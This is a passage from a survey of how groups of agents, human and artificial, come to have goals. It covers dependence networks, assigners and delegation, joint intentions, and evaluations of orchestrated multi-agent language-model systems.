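In both stories, both vandals want the picture destroyed, so on the uniform reading they have the same group goal either way. But in the second story each also wants the other to do her part, and this would affect what they do if something went wrong. If the guard lost interest and walked back toward the picture, the vandal who met him by accident might just leave, but the one who is there to distract him would have a reason to start another argument.

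The definition of full cooperation describes a state of mind and the dependence that makes it appropriate, so agents can meet it without acting. The two vandals have already met it in the café, even if the police arrest them there and they never reach the gallery. The definition also requires mutual knowledge, which the two generals could not achieve because their messenger might not get through.

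Accidental cooperation isn't determined by the vandals' minds alone. Suppose they come with the same goals and beliefs as before, but on a day when the guard is ill. Each can now destroy the picture without the other's help, so neither depends on the other and there is no accidental cooperation.

### Cooperation that nobody intends

In a market, buyers and sellers may regularly help one another without intending the overall result. Castelfranchi and Conte call this functional cooperation. They place it after cooperation planned by a chairman, who has the whole plan in mind even if the participants don't.

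They say a behavior has a function if it produces an effect that the agent neither intends nor knows about, and this effect makes the behavior more likely to recur. When a lion roars at another lion, a gazelle may hear and escape. That is an accident, because the gazelle's survival has no influence on whether lions go on roaring. But if lions that affect other lions by roaring leave more offspring, this effect helps explain why lions roar, even if no lion intends or knows about it.

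Castelfranchi and Conte apply this to producers and consumers. Producers want to sell, so they try to make useful products. Consumers want useful products and avoid bad ones. Together they raise the quality of what is on sale, although neither side is trying to do that. If some kettles leak, for example, people stop buying them. Their manufacturers then improve them or go out of business, while those that make good kettles grow. Consumers find that they get better products by choosing carefully, so they keep doing it. Castelfranchi and Conte conclude that the common goal of better products is not in anyone's mind, though a scientist observing the market may know about it.

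This looks more like exchange under the Rome group's own classification. The producers want sales and the consumers want working kettles, so they need each other for different goals. It counts as cooperation only if both sides serve the single goal of better quality, but the definition of dependence requires x to *have* the goal. Castelfranchi and Conte accept that they need a theory in which goals can exist outside the agents' minds, and so they give up the link to individual goals that made the original definition clear.

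The requirement that agents not know about the effect is also awkward, because it implies that a market could lose its function when the people in it learn how it works. If Searle's business-school graduates, who believe in the invisible hand, sold kettles, they might both know about and intend the effect on quality, so it wouldn't be a function.

Singh's core definition counts the polluters' unavoidable damage as intended. Castelfranchi and Conte's notion of a function helps here, because the damage is a function only if it keeps the polluters' projects going. But an effect can keep a behavior going without anyone wanting it. People in a crowded restaurant talk loudly to be heard, and the noise this creates makes everyone talk louder. If the diners don't notice this, the noise meets the definition of a function, yet nobody would say that the diners as a group want a noisy room.

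Castelfranchi and Conte can reply that the diners aren't cooperating, since the noise doesn't serve any diner's goals. They say that many such effects aren't useful to the agents involved. Functional cooperation therefore needs both a feedback loop and a benefit to the participants. Neither is a fact about what the participants want collectively, and whether there is a loop depends on the past. Two markets could have buyers and sellers with the same goals and beliefs today, even though one has been driving out bad kettles for years and the other has just opened. Better kettles would explain people's behavior in the first market but not in the second.

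### Later dependence networks

By the mid-1990s, researchers were building agents that could work out their own dependences. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) describes a system in which each agent stores the others' goals, abilities and plans and uses this information to find partners. Since the agents aren't assumed to be benevolent, they have to look for partners with a reason to agree.

In one of Sichman's examples, a specialist in multi-agent systems wants to write a paper on the foundations of the field but can't use the typesetting program LaTeX. A young colleague can use LaTeX and also wants to write such a paper, but has no plan for it. According to the specialist's plan, they need each other. The colleague can't infer this because he has no plan to infer it from. In Sichman's terms, the specialist has a "locally believed" mutual dependence. This case falls between the two gallery stories,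 since only one agent knows they could cooperate. Sichman expects an agent with no plan to be inclined to accept a proposal.

Two other researchers in the example could trade reviews, because one can assess papers on telecommunications but has to review one on signal processing, and the other is in the reverse position. Sichman's agents prefer mutual dependence to such trades, because a partner who wants the same result has no reason to take the help and give nothing back. They also prefer a dependence that both sides can infer from their own plans, because then neither has to convince the other.

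In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini (2010) complained that dependence theory had "several versions and no unified theory" and tried to give it a mathematical foundation. In their definition, one player depends on another for an outcome if the other's choice in that outcome is the best one for the first player, given what everyone else does. They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can help the other or refuse. Both get 2 if they both help and 1 if they both refuse. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3.

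Neither player depends on the other when both refuse, but when both help, each depends on the other because each is making the choice that is best for the other. Grossi and Turrini relate such circles of dependence to equilibria of a different game, in which each player chooses what the other does. In that game, each would make the other help, and neither would have a reason to change this.

In the original game, however, each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Two players who consider only their own payoffs will therefore both refuse, even though they need each other to reach the better outcome in which both help. Grossi and Turrini add agreements to solve this problem, turning circles of dependence into coalitions. In *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, they propose games in which a coalition can force an outcome only if its members' dependence is reciprocal.

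Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, extend dependence networks to humans working with artificial agents. They record what each agent needs, what it believes it needs, and what it thinks others believe they need. An agent can overlook a real dependence because it overestimates itself or underestimates someone else. It can also rely on an agent that cannot help. In their view, mutual dependence becomes the basis of true cooperation when both sides know about it.

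They also hold that agents don't really have a power unless they believe they have it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that objective dependence holds whatever the agents believe. If Ben could lift the latch but is convinced he can't, on this view he lacks the power. Ana then doesn't depend on him, although she needs him as much as before. It would be simpler to say that Ben has an ability he won't use.

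Recent work on agents often uses "dependence" for other relations. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) distinguishes functional dependency, in which data flows from one component to another; operational dependency, in which one component's health or delays affect another; and cognitive dependency, in which one component has to understand another's intention to decide well. For example, a database's agent announces that it is about to slow down, and a service that reads from the database reduces its demands. *AgentFlow* (2026) recovers dependencies from the source code of programs that use language models, so the analysis doesn't have to start from what any agent wants.

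*IMPACT* (2026), a simulation of a household in ancient Pompeii, is closer to the Rome group's idea. When the conditions for an agent's activity aren't met, the agent decides whether to wait or to send another agent an invitation or a request. If the other agent accepts, it adds the request to its plan. This resembles the path from dependence through influence to goal adoption.

### From dependence to a group goal

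Requiring mutual dependence excludes some of the collections that made the uniform and pooled readings look too broad. A thousand people who want rain don't depend on one another for it, because none of them can make it rain. Likewise, the loader in Hamburg doesn't depend on the vacuum cleaner in Lima.

But mutual dependence can't be enough for a group to want something. Imagine two castaways on opposite sides of an island. One has a flare gun, and the other has the only flares. Both want to be rescued, and each needs what the other has, but they never meet. They have a good reason to become a group, which the people in the drought lack, but they aren't one yet. Finding out about each other wouldn't be enough either, because each might know that they need each other and still stay away because he thinks the other is dangerous.

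Full cooperation adds the missing goal that both of them do their parts. We can reasonably say that a pair that meets this definition wants to be rescued, and we can explain this by facts about its members, only some of which are mental. If the flares are wet, the castaways can't signal to anyone, so they aren't mutually dependent and can't know that they are. They may still believe that they are, and row toward each other with the same intentions as if the flares were dry. If they want to be rescued *as a pair* even then, their beliefs about their dependence explain the pair's goal, and the objective relation explains only whether they will succeed.

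In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi argues that social goals in the members' minds hold joint activity together, and he criticizes the view that groups have a "shared mind". He thinks one can't reduce collective action to individual action without accounting for individuals' *social* action, meaning action based on beliefs or goals about other agents' minds. He also insists that thought, communication and agreement aren't enough for cooperation, and that a model must include structures that arise without anyone noticing.

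Those structures would have to explain the loader and the driver. The driver may depend on the loader, since it can't deliver a parcel that isn't in the van. But the loader wants only to load the parcel, which it can do alone, so the two are neither mutually nor reciprocally dependent. The Blues may not depend on each other either, since each may be able to reach its own square without help. Dependence starts from goals that individuals already have, so it can't by itself produce a group goal that none of them has.

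Delivering parcels could be a function of what two robots do without either robot knowing it. Suppose a program tries out thousands of pairs of robots, a loader and a driver, with random strategies and copies the pairs whose parcels reach the customer. After many rounds, the two robots' strategies fit together because such strategies led to deliveries. But someone had to write the program to count deliveries, and that person wanted the parcels delivered.

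## Groups in which one component assigns the tasks (from 1992)

The programmer who keeps only the robots that deliver parcels wants the parcels delivered but takes no part in delivering them. Many groups, however, include a member that has the result as its goal, works out what the others have to do, and gets them to do it. Examples are a foreman on a building site and a program that splits a question between several other programs. The goal of such a group may be easy to identify even though most of its members don't have it.

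### A chairman with a plan

In their 1992 paper, Castelfranchi and Conte attribute the plan that the two vandals made in the café to a third person instead, the chairman. She owns other pictures by the same painter and expects them to be worth more once this one is destroyed. She gets one person to distract the guard and another to tear the picture. The two needn't know about each other, or even that the chairman exists. This is out-designed cooperation, in which the common goal and the plan for reaching it are in a single mind.

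The workers usually have a plan of exchange, in which each adopts one of the chairman's goals in return for some benefit. Mixed cases are common, because workers often know some or all of the plan, and the chairman may carry out part of it herself. Castelfranchi and Conte find the same structure in many organizations, where somebody has designed a set of roles to serve the institution's task.

Parts of this account are hard to reconcile. A worker who adopts the chairman's goal for money must at least know that somebody is paying. If he doesn't know she exists, she has to manipulate him, perhaps by spreading a rumor that the guard has insulted his mother. He may then start the argument she wants, but he hasn't adopted any of her goals. The chairman is also supposed to know that the two workers are mutually dependent, which by the definition means that both want the picture destroyed, but a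 worker who wants only his fee doesn't want that. It would be simpler to say that the chairman depends on both of them.

Singh had described a group with a commander two years earlier. In the first version of his pursuit game, the designer decides which side of Red each Blue will take, while in the other version Blue 1 decides. Blue 1's strategy is to begin by assigning the squares around Red and commanding the other Blues to go to them. The group also has a restriction that the other Blues obey Blue 1. Their own strategies only take them to some square next to Red, so without this restriction all three might head for the same one.

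Singh again says that the group intends to win. But on his core definition, even Blue 1 doesn't intend to win, because its own strategy guarantees only that it will give the right commands and take its own square. The others' obedience is a fact about the group. Castelfranchi and Conte would presumably say that Blue 1 has the goal of winning if it chose the squares in order to trap Red. Most people would also say that a commander has that goal.

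In the contract net, machines bid for pieces of one another's tasks. A machine that wins a piece may become an assigner itself by splitting the piece and awarding the parts to others. A bidder needs information about the piece it is bidding for, but not about the task the piece came from. The same machine can therefore represent the whole of one goal and only part of another.

### Contracting out and delegation

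Hiring someone is different from making a plan with them. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) describe two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan the lasagna, and both of them the dessert. For this to be a collaborative plan, they must mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for the dinner. Each must also intend that the dinner get made and that the other succeed at their part. Kate therefore has a reason not to use the only large pan while Dan needs it, even if she doesn't know how he makes lasagna.

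Kate also has to do the 30,000-mile maintenance on her car, and she may contract out the oil change. Grosz and Kraus treat this as a step in Kate's individual plan. The mechanic changes the oil but needn't intend that the car get the rest of its maintenance. A group can contract out work as well. If Kate and Dan renovate their house and hire someone to redo the floors, all three contribute to the renovation, but only Kate and Dan need to have a collaborative plan for it.

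In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi builds contracts, cooperation and organizations out of goal delegation, in which an agent relies on another's action as part of its own plan, and goal adoption, in which an agent takes on another's goal. He distinguishes levels of delegation that leave the other agent different amounts of autonomy. A customer might tell a painter to cover the wall with two coats of a particular white paint, or only to make the room brighter by Friday. The painter needs to know much more about what the customer wants to follow the second instruction, so how much a worker is told of the assigner's goal depends partly on how the assigner delegates.

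This is also an alternative to the "shared mind" view of organizations that Castelfranchi criticizes. The customer has a goal about what the painter does, and the painter has a goal because the customer has it. Both attitudes are about another individual, and neither requires a shared mind.

### One parcel, three jobs

Suppose a warehouse uses three robots from different companies. A picker fetches parcels from the shelves, a loader puts them in a van, and a driver takes the van to its destination. Each robot accepts any job that earns its owner a fee. A fourth agent, the dispatcher, wants a certain parcel to reach a customer. It sends the jobs one at a time, waiting for each robot to report before it sends the next.

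| Agent | Goal about the whole delivery | Goal about a part | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | The parcel reaches the customer | Each robot does its job | The three jobs, in this order, will deliver the parcel; each robot will do what it has accepted |
| Picker | None | The parcel is at the loading bay | The dispatcher wants the parcel at the bay |
| Loader | None | The parcel is in the van | The dispatcher wants the parcel in the van |
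| Driver | None | The van is at a certain address | The dispatcher wants the van at that address |

The robots have no beliefs about one another. The driver doesn't know what is in the van, and the loader doesn't know where it is going.

Only the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered, so these four agents have that goal on the pooled reading but not on the uniform one. Without the dispatcher, the pooled goals are to have the parcel at the bay, the parcel in the van and the van at the customer's address. All three could be met without a delivery if the van made the trip empty and the loader filled it afterward, because only the dispatcher's plan specifies the order of the jobs.

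There is no joint intention either. But it seems natural to say that the warehouse is trying to deliver the parcel, and the dispatcher is the obvious reason. The explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. One member of the group, the assigner, wants p.
2. The assigner believes that p will come about if the other members do certain things, and for that reason it assigns one of these things to each of them.
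3. Each of the others adopts its part because the assigner has assigned it.
4. If the first three statements are true of a group, the group wants p.
5. Therefore the assigner's goal, the assignments and their adoption explain why the group wants p.

The fourth statement is the controversial one, because someone could accept the others and still deny that the group wants anything. But if it is true, the argument gives a reduction even though no two workers share an intention or know of each other. The account isn't circular, because none of the first three statements mentions an attitude of the group.

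The facts in it are about members, but they aren't all mental. An assignment is an act, and the "because" in the third statement is a causal connection. Suppose the dispatcher's message to the loader gets lost, but at the same moment a fault makes the loader believe it has received that message. All four agents could have the same mental states as in the table. The parcel would still arrive, but by luck, and the loader wouldn't be acting on the dispatcher's assignment. So on this account, the group's goal depends on both the members' attitudes and how they came to have them.

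The account requires much less communication than mutual belief does, because nobody has to know that everyone else has been informed. One message has to reach each robot, and each robot's report has to reach the dispatcher if another job depends on it.

### When the assigner leaves or makes a mistake

If the dispatcher crashes before sending the driver a job, the loaded van stays where it is. If it crashes just after sending the job, the parcel still arrives, although no member of the group then has the goal of delivering it. The dispatcher's earlier goal still explains the delivery, much as a person's wishes can explain why a letter he posted is on its way after his death.

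After the dispatcher's crash, however, nobody will send another van if this one breaks down, because the driver's only goal was to get that van to that address. It seems best to say that the group no longer has the goal of delivering the parcel and is merely finishing what the dispatcher started. The first statement in the argument therefore has to be true when the group is supposed to have the goal.

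Groups can protect themselves against such a loss. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) imagines friends who appoint a captain for a sailing trip because they coordinated badly in storms on an earlier one. If they agree only to follow a particular person, they have to negotiate again when she leaves. They could instead agree to follow whoever is the most experienced sailor aboard. This creates an office that can pass from one person to another, and the friends may also agree that a former captain's orders stay in force until a new captain cancels them. The group's goal can then outlast its assigner, provided that the successor takes it up.

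A group can also have an assigner that makes a mistake. Suppose the dispatcher confuses two customers and sends the van to Mill Street when the parcel should go to Hill Street. On Singh's core definition, the group intends the parcel to reach Mill Street, because that is what will happen if everyone succeeds. On the present account, the group wants the parcel to reach the right customer and is making a mistake. Singh's definition is better for predicting where the van will go this morning, while the present account explains why the dispatcher will call it back when the customer complains.

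But the second statement places no limit on how foolish the assigner's beliefs may be. If the dispatcher thinks that parcels deliver themselves when the floor is clean, and assigns all three robots to sweep, the argument implies that the group wants the parcel delivered. It would be more natural to say that the dispatcher wants this and the robots are sweeping. Perhaps the group has the goal only if the assignments are a recognizable attempt to reach it, though it is hard to say how good the attempt must be.

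### Schedulers and committees

The dispatcher could be replaced with a few lines of code that send each robot its job whenever a parcel appears on a list. The code has no beliefs about what the jobs achieve, and it would keep sending them even if the customer had died or the town had flooded. If the code doesn't want anything, the first statement is false. But the robots would still receive the same messages and respond in the same way.

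One could look for the goal in the programmer's mind, but the programmer needn't be a member of the group. This would explain the goal by someone's mental states without reducing it to facts about the group's members. Outsiders do sometimes determine what a group is doing, as when a coach picks a football team's captain or a law firm responds to the legal troubles of the company that hired it. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello use such cases in *Hybrid collective intentionality* to argue that the members' own attitudes are not enough to ground those of the collective.

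Castelfranchi and Conte would treat some schedulers as functional cooperation, in which natural or cultural selection replaces the chairman. Their examples from distributed AI include "blackboard" systems, in which programs communicate through a common store of data, and a scheduler that works like a market. They point out that agents in many such systems have no representation of a joint plan or common goal. But a newly installed scheduler has no history of selection, so at first it would have only its programmer's purpose.

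It isn't always clear whether a scheduler has goals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which fixed code divides the work from those in which a language model examines the task and decides how to divide it. To reorganize a large program, for example, the model has to find out which files depend on which before it can choose the files to change. There is more reason to say that a component wants the result if it changes its assignments when the old ones would fail than if it sends out the same jobs regardless. This is a matter of degree, so it may sometimes be indeterminate whether a scheduler has a goal.

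If a committee of three managers must agree on what the robots do, the assigner is itself a group, so the argument only explains one group's goal by another's. If one manager tells the other two what to say, the same explanation works again. But if the managers have a joint intention to get the parcel delivered, the explanation does rest on a shared intention, which the managers hold and the robots know nothing about.

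If the managers vote, the committee may decide on something that no manager wants. Shapiro notes that legislators sometimes vote for a bill hoping it will fail. If enough of them miscalculate, the bill passes and officials carry it out, though perhaps nobody in the majority wanted it to pass. The argument can't explain such a goal, because it starts from an individual assigner's goal and here there is none.

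An assigner can also be divided without being a committee. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a planner splits a task and decides how workers should collaborate on each piece, while a separate matcher chooses the workers. This separation is meant to let the same planner direct new workers without further training. Neither component can make a complete assignment alone, but the matcher can be seen as another worker whose job is to find someone suitable, so the planner's goal can still explain what the group is doing.

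### Taking orders and sharing intentions

A critic might say that adoption is a shared intention under another name. The dispatcher wants the loader to load the parcel, the loader wants to load it because the dispatcher does, and both may know this. Shapiro defines authority within a joint activity in similar terms. One person has authority over another when:

- the first intends the second to adopt her directives as part of his plans and to change his other plans to fit;
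- the second intends to do so;
- this is common knowledge between them.

These intentions interlock, although unlike Bratman's they assign different roles to the two people. So an assigner may well share an intention with each worker. But any intention the dispatcher and the loader share is about loading. It doesn't follow that the loader intends that they deliver the parcel, or shares any intention with the driver.

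Shapiro illustrates this with an example of alienated workers. Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them. He has Baker scrape off the old paint and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, since he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have had a reason to pick up a brush, tell Abel or argue with Charlie. He does nothing, so Shapiro concludes that he never had the intention. If Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they will still have painted the house together.

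Whether the two painters share an intention depends on how Abel pays them. If neither gets any money until the whole house is painted, each has a reason to intend that the two of them paint it, however much they dislike Abel. An assigner can therefore create a shared intention by rewarding workers for the finished job, or make one unnecessary by rewarding each worker for their own part.

Shapiro thinks Baker and Charlie share a plan. Abel designed it for them, and each accepts it, which means he will do his own part and let the other do his. They also settle conflicts peacefully, and all of this is common knowledge. Their connection is weaker than a joint intention, because Baker doesn't care whether the house gets painted, but it is stronger than the one between the robots, which know nothing of each other and have no commitment to let each other work. Anyone who thinks a group needs a connection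 like Baker and Charlie's before it can want something will reject the fourth statement as it stands.

The assigner may not even need to intend the result. In another of Shapiro's examples, a father asks his children to pick up their toys. He only hopes that they will, because he doesn't think his request settles whether they do. Each child complies to please him, and would be happy if the others didn't, since the child would then make a better impression. They clean the room together although nobody intended them to. This supports stating the argument in terms of what the assigner wants rather than intends.

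### Authority in large groups

Shared intentions are unnecessary in a large organization, and they are also hard to form. The philosopher David Velleman objected to Bratman that I can't settle what *we* will do if it is also up to you. Bratman replied that I can if I am confident that my intention will lead you to form a matching one. Shapiro accepts that this may work for two people painting a house. But most employees of a company like Microsoft have never heard of one another, so their intentions can't depend on each other in this way. Some also care only about their salaries, which they get whether or not the product succeeds.

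An assigner avoids both problems. If a thousand employees each have an understanding with a manager, there are at most a thousand small agreements, and none has to mention the other employees. Shapiro adds that a large group needs only most of its members to accept the plan, since a few will always be lazy, rebellious or corrupt. The army could then have a plan to take the hill despite Singh's spy.

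Authority on this scale also depends less on what the person in charge is thinking. Once most people in an organization accept a rule that gives an official certain powers, she has those powers whatever she intends. When a bank manager stamps a loan application "Approved", the staff pay out the money even if he picked up the wrong stamp. They have adopted the task he assigned, although he never had the goal of making this loan. To explain what the bank is doing, we need the rule about stamps and the staff's acceptance of it. The argument from the assigner's goal therefore works best for small groups under one person, and less well for the institutions where assigning work is most common.

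### The group's will or the assigner's

If the dispatcher's goal explains everything, why attribute a goal to the group at all? Kate's car gets its oil changed because Kate wants it maintained. We say that she has hired help, not that she and the mechanic, as a group, want the car maintained. The same description seems right for the chairman and her vandals.

The argument also implies that groups have more goals than they do. The chairman wants the picture destroyed because this will make her own pictures more valuable. She believes that the vandals' actions will have this effect, she hired them for that reason, and they have adopted their parts. This meets all the conditions, so the argument implies that the group wants her to get richer. Similarly, if a manager organizes a delivery to win a promotion, it implies that the warehouse wants her promoted.

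The obvious remedy is to count only the goals that an assigner has as part of her job. The manager's job includes getting parcels delivered but not getting herself promoted. Brouwer and colleagues include a similar condition when they list the states that can realize a collective's intentions. The list includes intentions that a member forms while acting in an official role, and decisions that members with authority make, alone or jointly, and that other members carry out. However, what belongs to the manager's job depends on rules, contracts and what other people accept, so we can't identify it from her mental states alone.

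This suggests that we can tell a group's will from one member's by considering what would happen if someone with the same job but different private ambitions replaced the assigner. A new warehouse manager would still have the robots deliver parcels, so delivering parcels is plausibly a goal of the warehouse. Destroying the picture was the chairman's own goal, which she used the vandals to achieve. She had no job that somebody else could take over, and a successor would have no reason to want the picture destroyed unless he happened to own some of the other pictures.

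Christian List and Philip Pettit accept in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group agent can exist without a joint intention. One of their cases is an organization made up of cells whose members don't know what the whole is doing. An escape network in an occupied country could work this way, with one cell forging papers, another renting rooms, and a third driving people to the border, thinking the passengers are smugglers. If a single organizer keeps the plan in her head, this is out-designed cooperation, and her arrest would end it. If the network instead has several organizers who can replace one another, and standing rules for reconnecting a cell that has lost its contact, it could keep getting people out after losing any one organizer.

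In the second version, it is more reasonable to say that the network has a goal, even though the forgers and drivers know no more than before. The difference is in how the organizers could replace one another, which isn't a fact about any worker's mind. But the organizers' goals still matter. If all the organizers were gone and the cells kept responding to messages from an automatic transmitter, the network would be like the robots with the goal-less scheduler.

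### Lead agents and subagents

Many recent AI systems that use language models have an explicit assigner. A language model is a program that produces text, and it can act as an agent when other software lets it use tools such as a search engine. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates several subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each subagent searches separately and returns what it found. The lead agent then combines the results and decides whether to create more subagents. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

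The lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, a format for the results, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. While the subagents work, they can't coordinate with each other and the lead agent can't redirect them. The goals are therefore distributed much as they are in the warehouse. But the robots' owners had their own reasons for accepting the jobs, whereas a subagent exists only because the lead agent had a job for it. The subagent has its goal because the lead agent gave it one, so it satisfies the third statement, but it isn't exchanging anything.

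The pattern is now common in programming tools. *MS-Eval* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it. Only the main agent can delegate, and each subagent has its own context window and a restricted set of tools. The separate context windows keep the details of a subtask from filling up the main agent's.

Two of the warehouse dispatcher's problems also came up at Anthropic. Early lead agents gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each had adopted the job as it understood it, but together the jobs didn't meet the lead agent's goal. A lead agent can also lose its own plan, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent therefore saves the plan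 in a separate memory at the start, so that it can consult the plan if it later loses the beginning of its text.

A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. On one task, it found the board members of all the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, which a single agent searching step by step failed to do. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may have come from doing more work rather than from having one agent assign the tasks.

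In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving single agents and teams equal computing budgets. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the results. In decentralized teams, the agents exchanged messages until they reached a consensus. The table gives each design's average change in performance compared with a single agent.

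| Task | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis divides well, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but crafting an object doesn't. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object in three turns. In a centralized team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting, although only the last job was necessary. The workers did what the orchestrator asked, and the team did worse because of it. The small gap on financial analysis between teams with and without an orchestrator also shows that a group can work toward a goal about as well without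 one.

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' records to estimate how much errors added to the work. They estimated a factor of 4.4 for centralized teams and 17.2 for teams whose agents worked separately and had their answers simply joined together. The difference suggests that an orchestrator catches mistakes, but the factor didn't significantly predict performance once they controlled for other features of the teams. The teams' actual failure rates were also only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

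In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models that could only assign tasks. The orchestrator created subagents, chose a model for each and combined their results, but it couldn't use tools or answer by itself. It had the whole goal but only part of the task's context. Across eight kinds of task and 400 samples, the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 points out of 100, and the weakest, a small Qwen model, averaged 25.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 when it directed other agents and 23.8 when it worked alone.

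A team with a bad assigner can do worse than any of its workers would alone. On a task that involved downloading batches of files, the team scored 21.7 when the small Qwen model assigned the work, while each of the six models in the pool of workers scored at least 33 by itself. Gao and colleagues also found that orchestrators were generally better at dividing work and choosing workers than at combining the results. In the warehouse, there are no results to combine, because the parcel is either at the customer's door or not. When the goal is a survey article, the assigner has to judge from the parts whether its goal has been met.

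The lead agent usually gets its own goal from a user, much as the subagents get theirs from the lead agent. If the user wants an answer in order to win a bet, the system does not acquire the goal of winning the bet, because the lead agent adopts only the goal of answering the question. If the lead agent misreads the question and passes on only the subtasks, the subagents will research the wrong question and have no way to notice. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a design that makes this less likely. Each subtask has a separate orchestrator, and every orchestrator receives the original task along with its own objective. The workers below them still do their assignments and report back.

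## What explicit joint intentions add to working teams (from 1992)

When a power line fails, one program can monitor the network while others work out which area has lost power and which piece of equipment is at fault. Around 1990, Nicholas Jennings built a system called GRATE to coordinate such programs, or agents, with an electricity network in northern Spain as his main test case. The agents often became uncoordinated when something unexpected happened. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) reports that agents kept working on a goal after one of them had found that it was obsolete. Some dropped a job for a more urgent one without telling whoever had requested the first, and others waited for results that nobody was producing any more. Jennings concluded that the agents knew too little about what working together involves.

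### Commitment to a goal and to a plan

Jennings's remedy, joint responsibility, starts from joint persistent goals, which oblige partners to tell each other when a goal is achieved or impossible. It adds a commitment to a common plan. One agent has to notice that a job needs several agents and find others who are willing to help. They must then agree that they need a common plan, which they may work out later, and accept a code of conduct for as long as the job lasts. Under this code, an agent may drop its commitment to the plan only if it believes one of the following, or learns that a teammate does:

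- the result of some step is already available;
- following the plan doesn't lead to the goal;
- some step is impossible;
- somebody hasn't done a step as agreed.

An agent that drops the plan must try to make this mutually believed. The group can then look for another plan, whereas dropping the goal ends the joint activity. Two people moving a piano can go home if the buyer cancels, but if the stairs turn out to be too narrow, they may still be able to get it in through a window.

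Under this definition, a committed member must believe that it will do its share of the plan and must also do it, so whether a group meets the definition depends on its members' behavior as well as their mental states.

### Three groups of fault-finders

Jennings tested the model in a simulation with three agents. A monitor checks the state of the network every seven cycles, a second agent identifies the blackout area, and a diagnoser looks for the faulty equipment. The whole job takes 68 cycles. He organized the agents in three ways:

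- Responsible agents follow the model.
- Implicit agents have no joint intentions. Each has its own intentions and sends the others the kinds of data that they are known to find useful.
- Selfish agents form joint intentions and agree on plans just as responsible agents do, but one that discovers a problem stops work without telling the others.

He measured wasted effort as the number of cycles an agent keeps working after the job has become pointless or the plan has failed. If the fault corrects itself soon after the job begins, the monitor in the responsible group notices at the end of its current check and tells the others, who stop one cycle later. In the selfish group, the monitor stops, but the diagnoser spends most of the 68 cycles looking for a fault that no longer exists.

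Implicit agents sometimes do as well as responsible ones, depending on what has gone wrong:

| Problem | Do the others find out in the responsible group? | In the implicit group? | In the selfish group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was only temporary | Yes | Yes | No |
| The network has changed, so the diagnosis uses an outdated model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Too much data is missing for a diagnosis | Yes | No | No |
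| The monitor has lost its source of data | Yes | No | No |

The first two problems produce information about the network, which implicit agents share anyway, but the other two concern an agent's own progress, which implicit agents don't report. When the diagnoser gives up for lack of data, the implicit monitor would keep checking the network forever, so Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles.

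He then varied the chance of a problem from 0 to 100%, averaging 100 runs each time. The responsible group wasted the least effort and the selfish group the most. In a separate test, he interrupted the agents with extra tasks. Responsible agents reported their delays so their teammates could do other work, while implicit agents waited for results.

Responsibility also delays the start of work. When each message took one cycle, the responsible group started at cycle 19, while the first implicit agent started at cycle 7. At 15 cycles per message, the responsible group didn't start until cycle 131. Jennings attributes the delay to his planning procedure, which negotiates every job from scratch, and thinks a better one would reduce it but probably not eliminate it.

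The selfish group did worst even though its members had formed joint intentions in Jennings's sense. By Levesque, Cohen and Nunes's definition, they never had a joint persistent goal, since they weren't committed to reporting problems. Under either definition, the benefit came from the reports. A designer could presumably get much of it by adding a rule that implicit agents announce when they give up a task. GRATE already had a similar rule for finished tasks, which Jennings had included because it seemed useful. He argues that a general model makes a designer less likely to overlook an important kind of case.

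### Helicopters that left each other behind

Milind Tambe had similar trouble with simulated helicopter pilots, which he had built for military training exercises. In the main scenario, a company of up to eight helicopters flies to a holding point and waits while one or two scouts look ahead, then moves forward to attack. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine ways in which this had gone wrong in 1995 and 1996. Among them:

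- A commander broke off an attack and flew home alone, leaving his company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders first and flew off without the rest.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company failed to conclude that its mission was over.

The pilots had been following coordination plans that Tambe's team wrote for particular situations. Each pilot's program represented its own activities, so it did not distinguish activities of the whole company, such as "engage the enemy", from others, such as "hide behind the hill".

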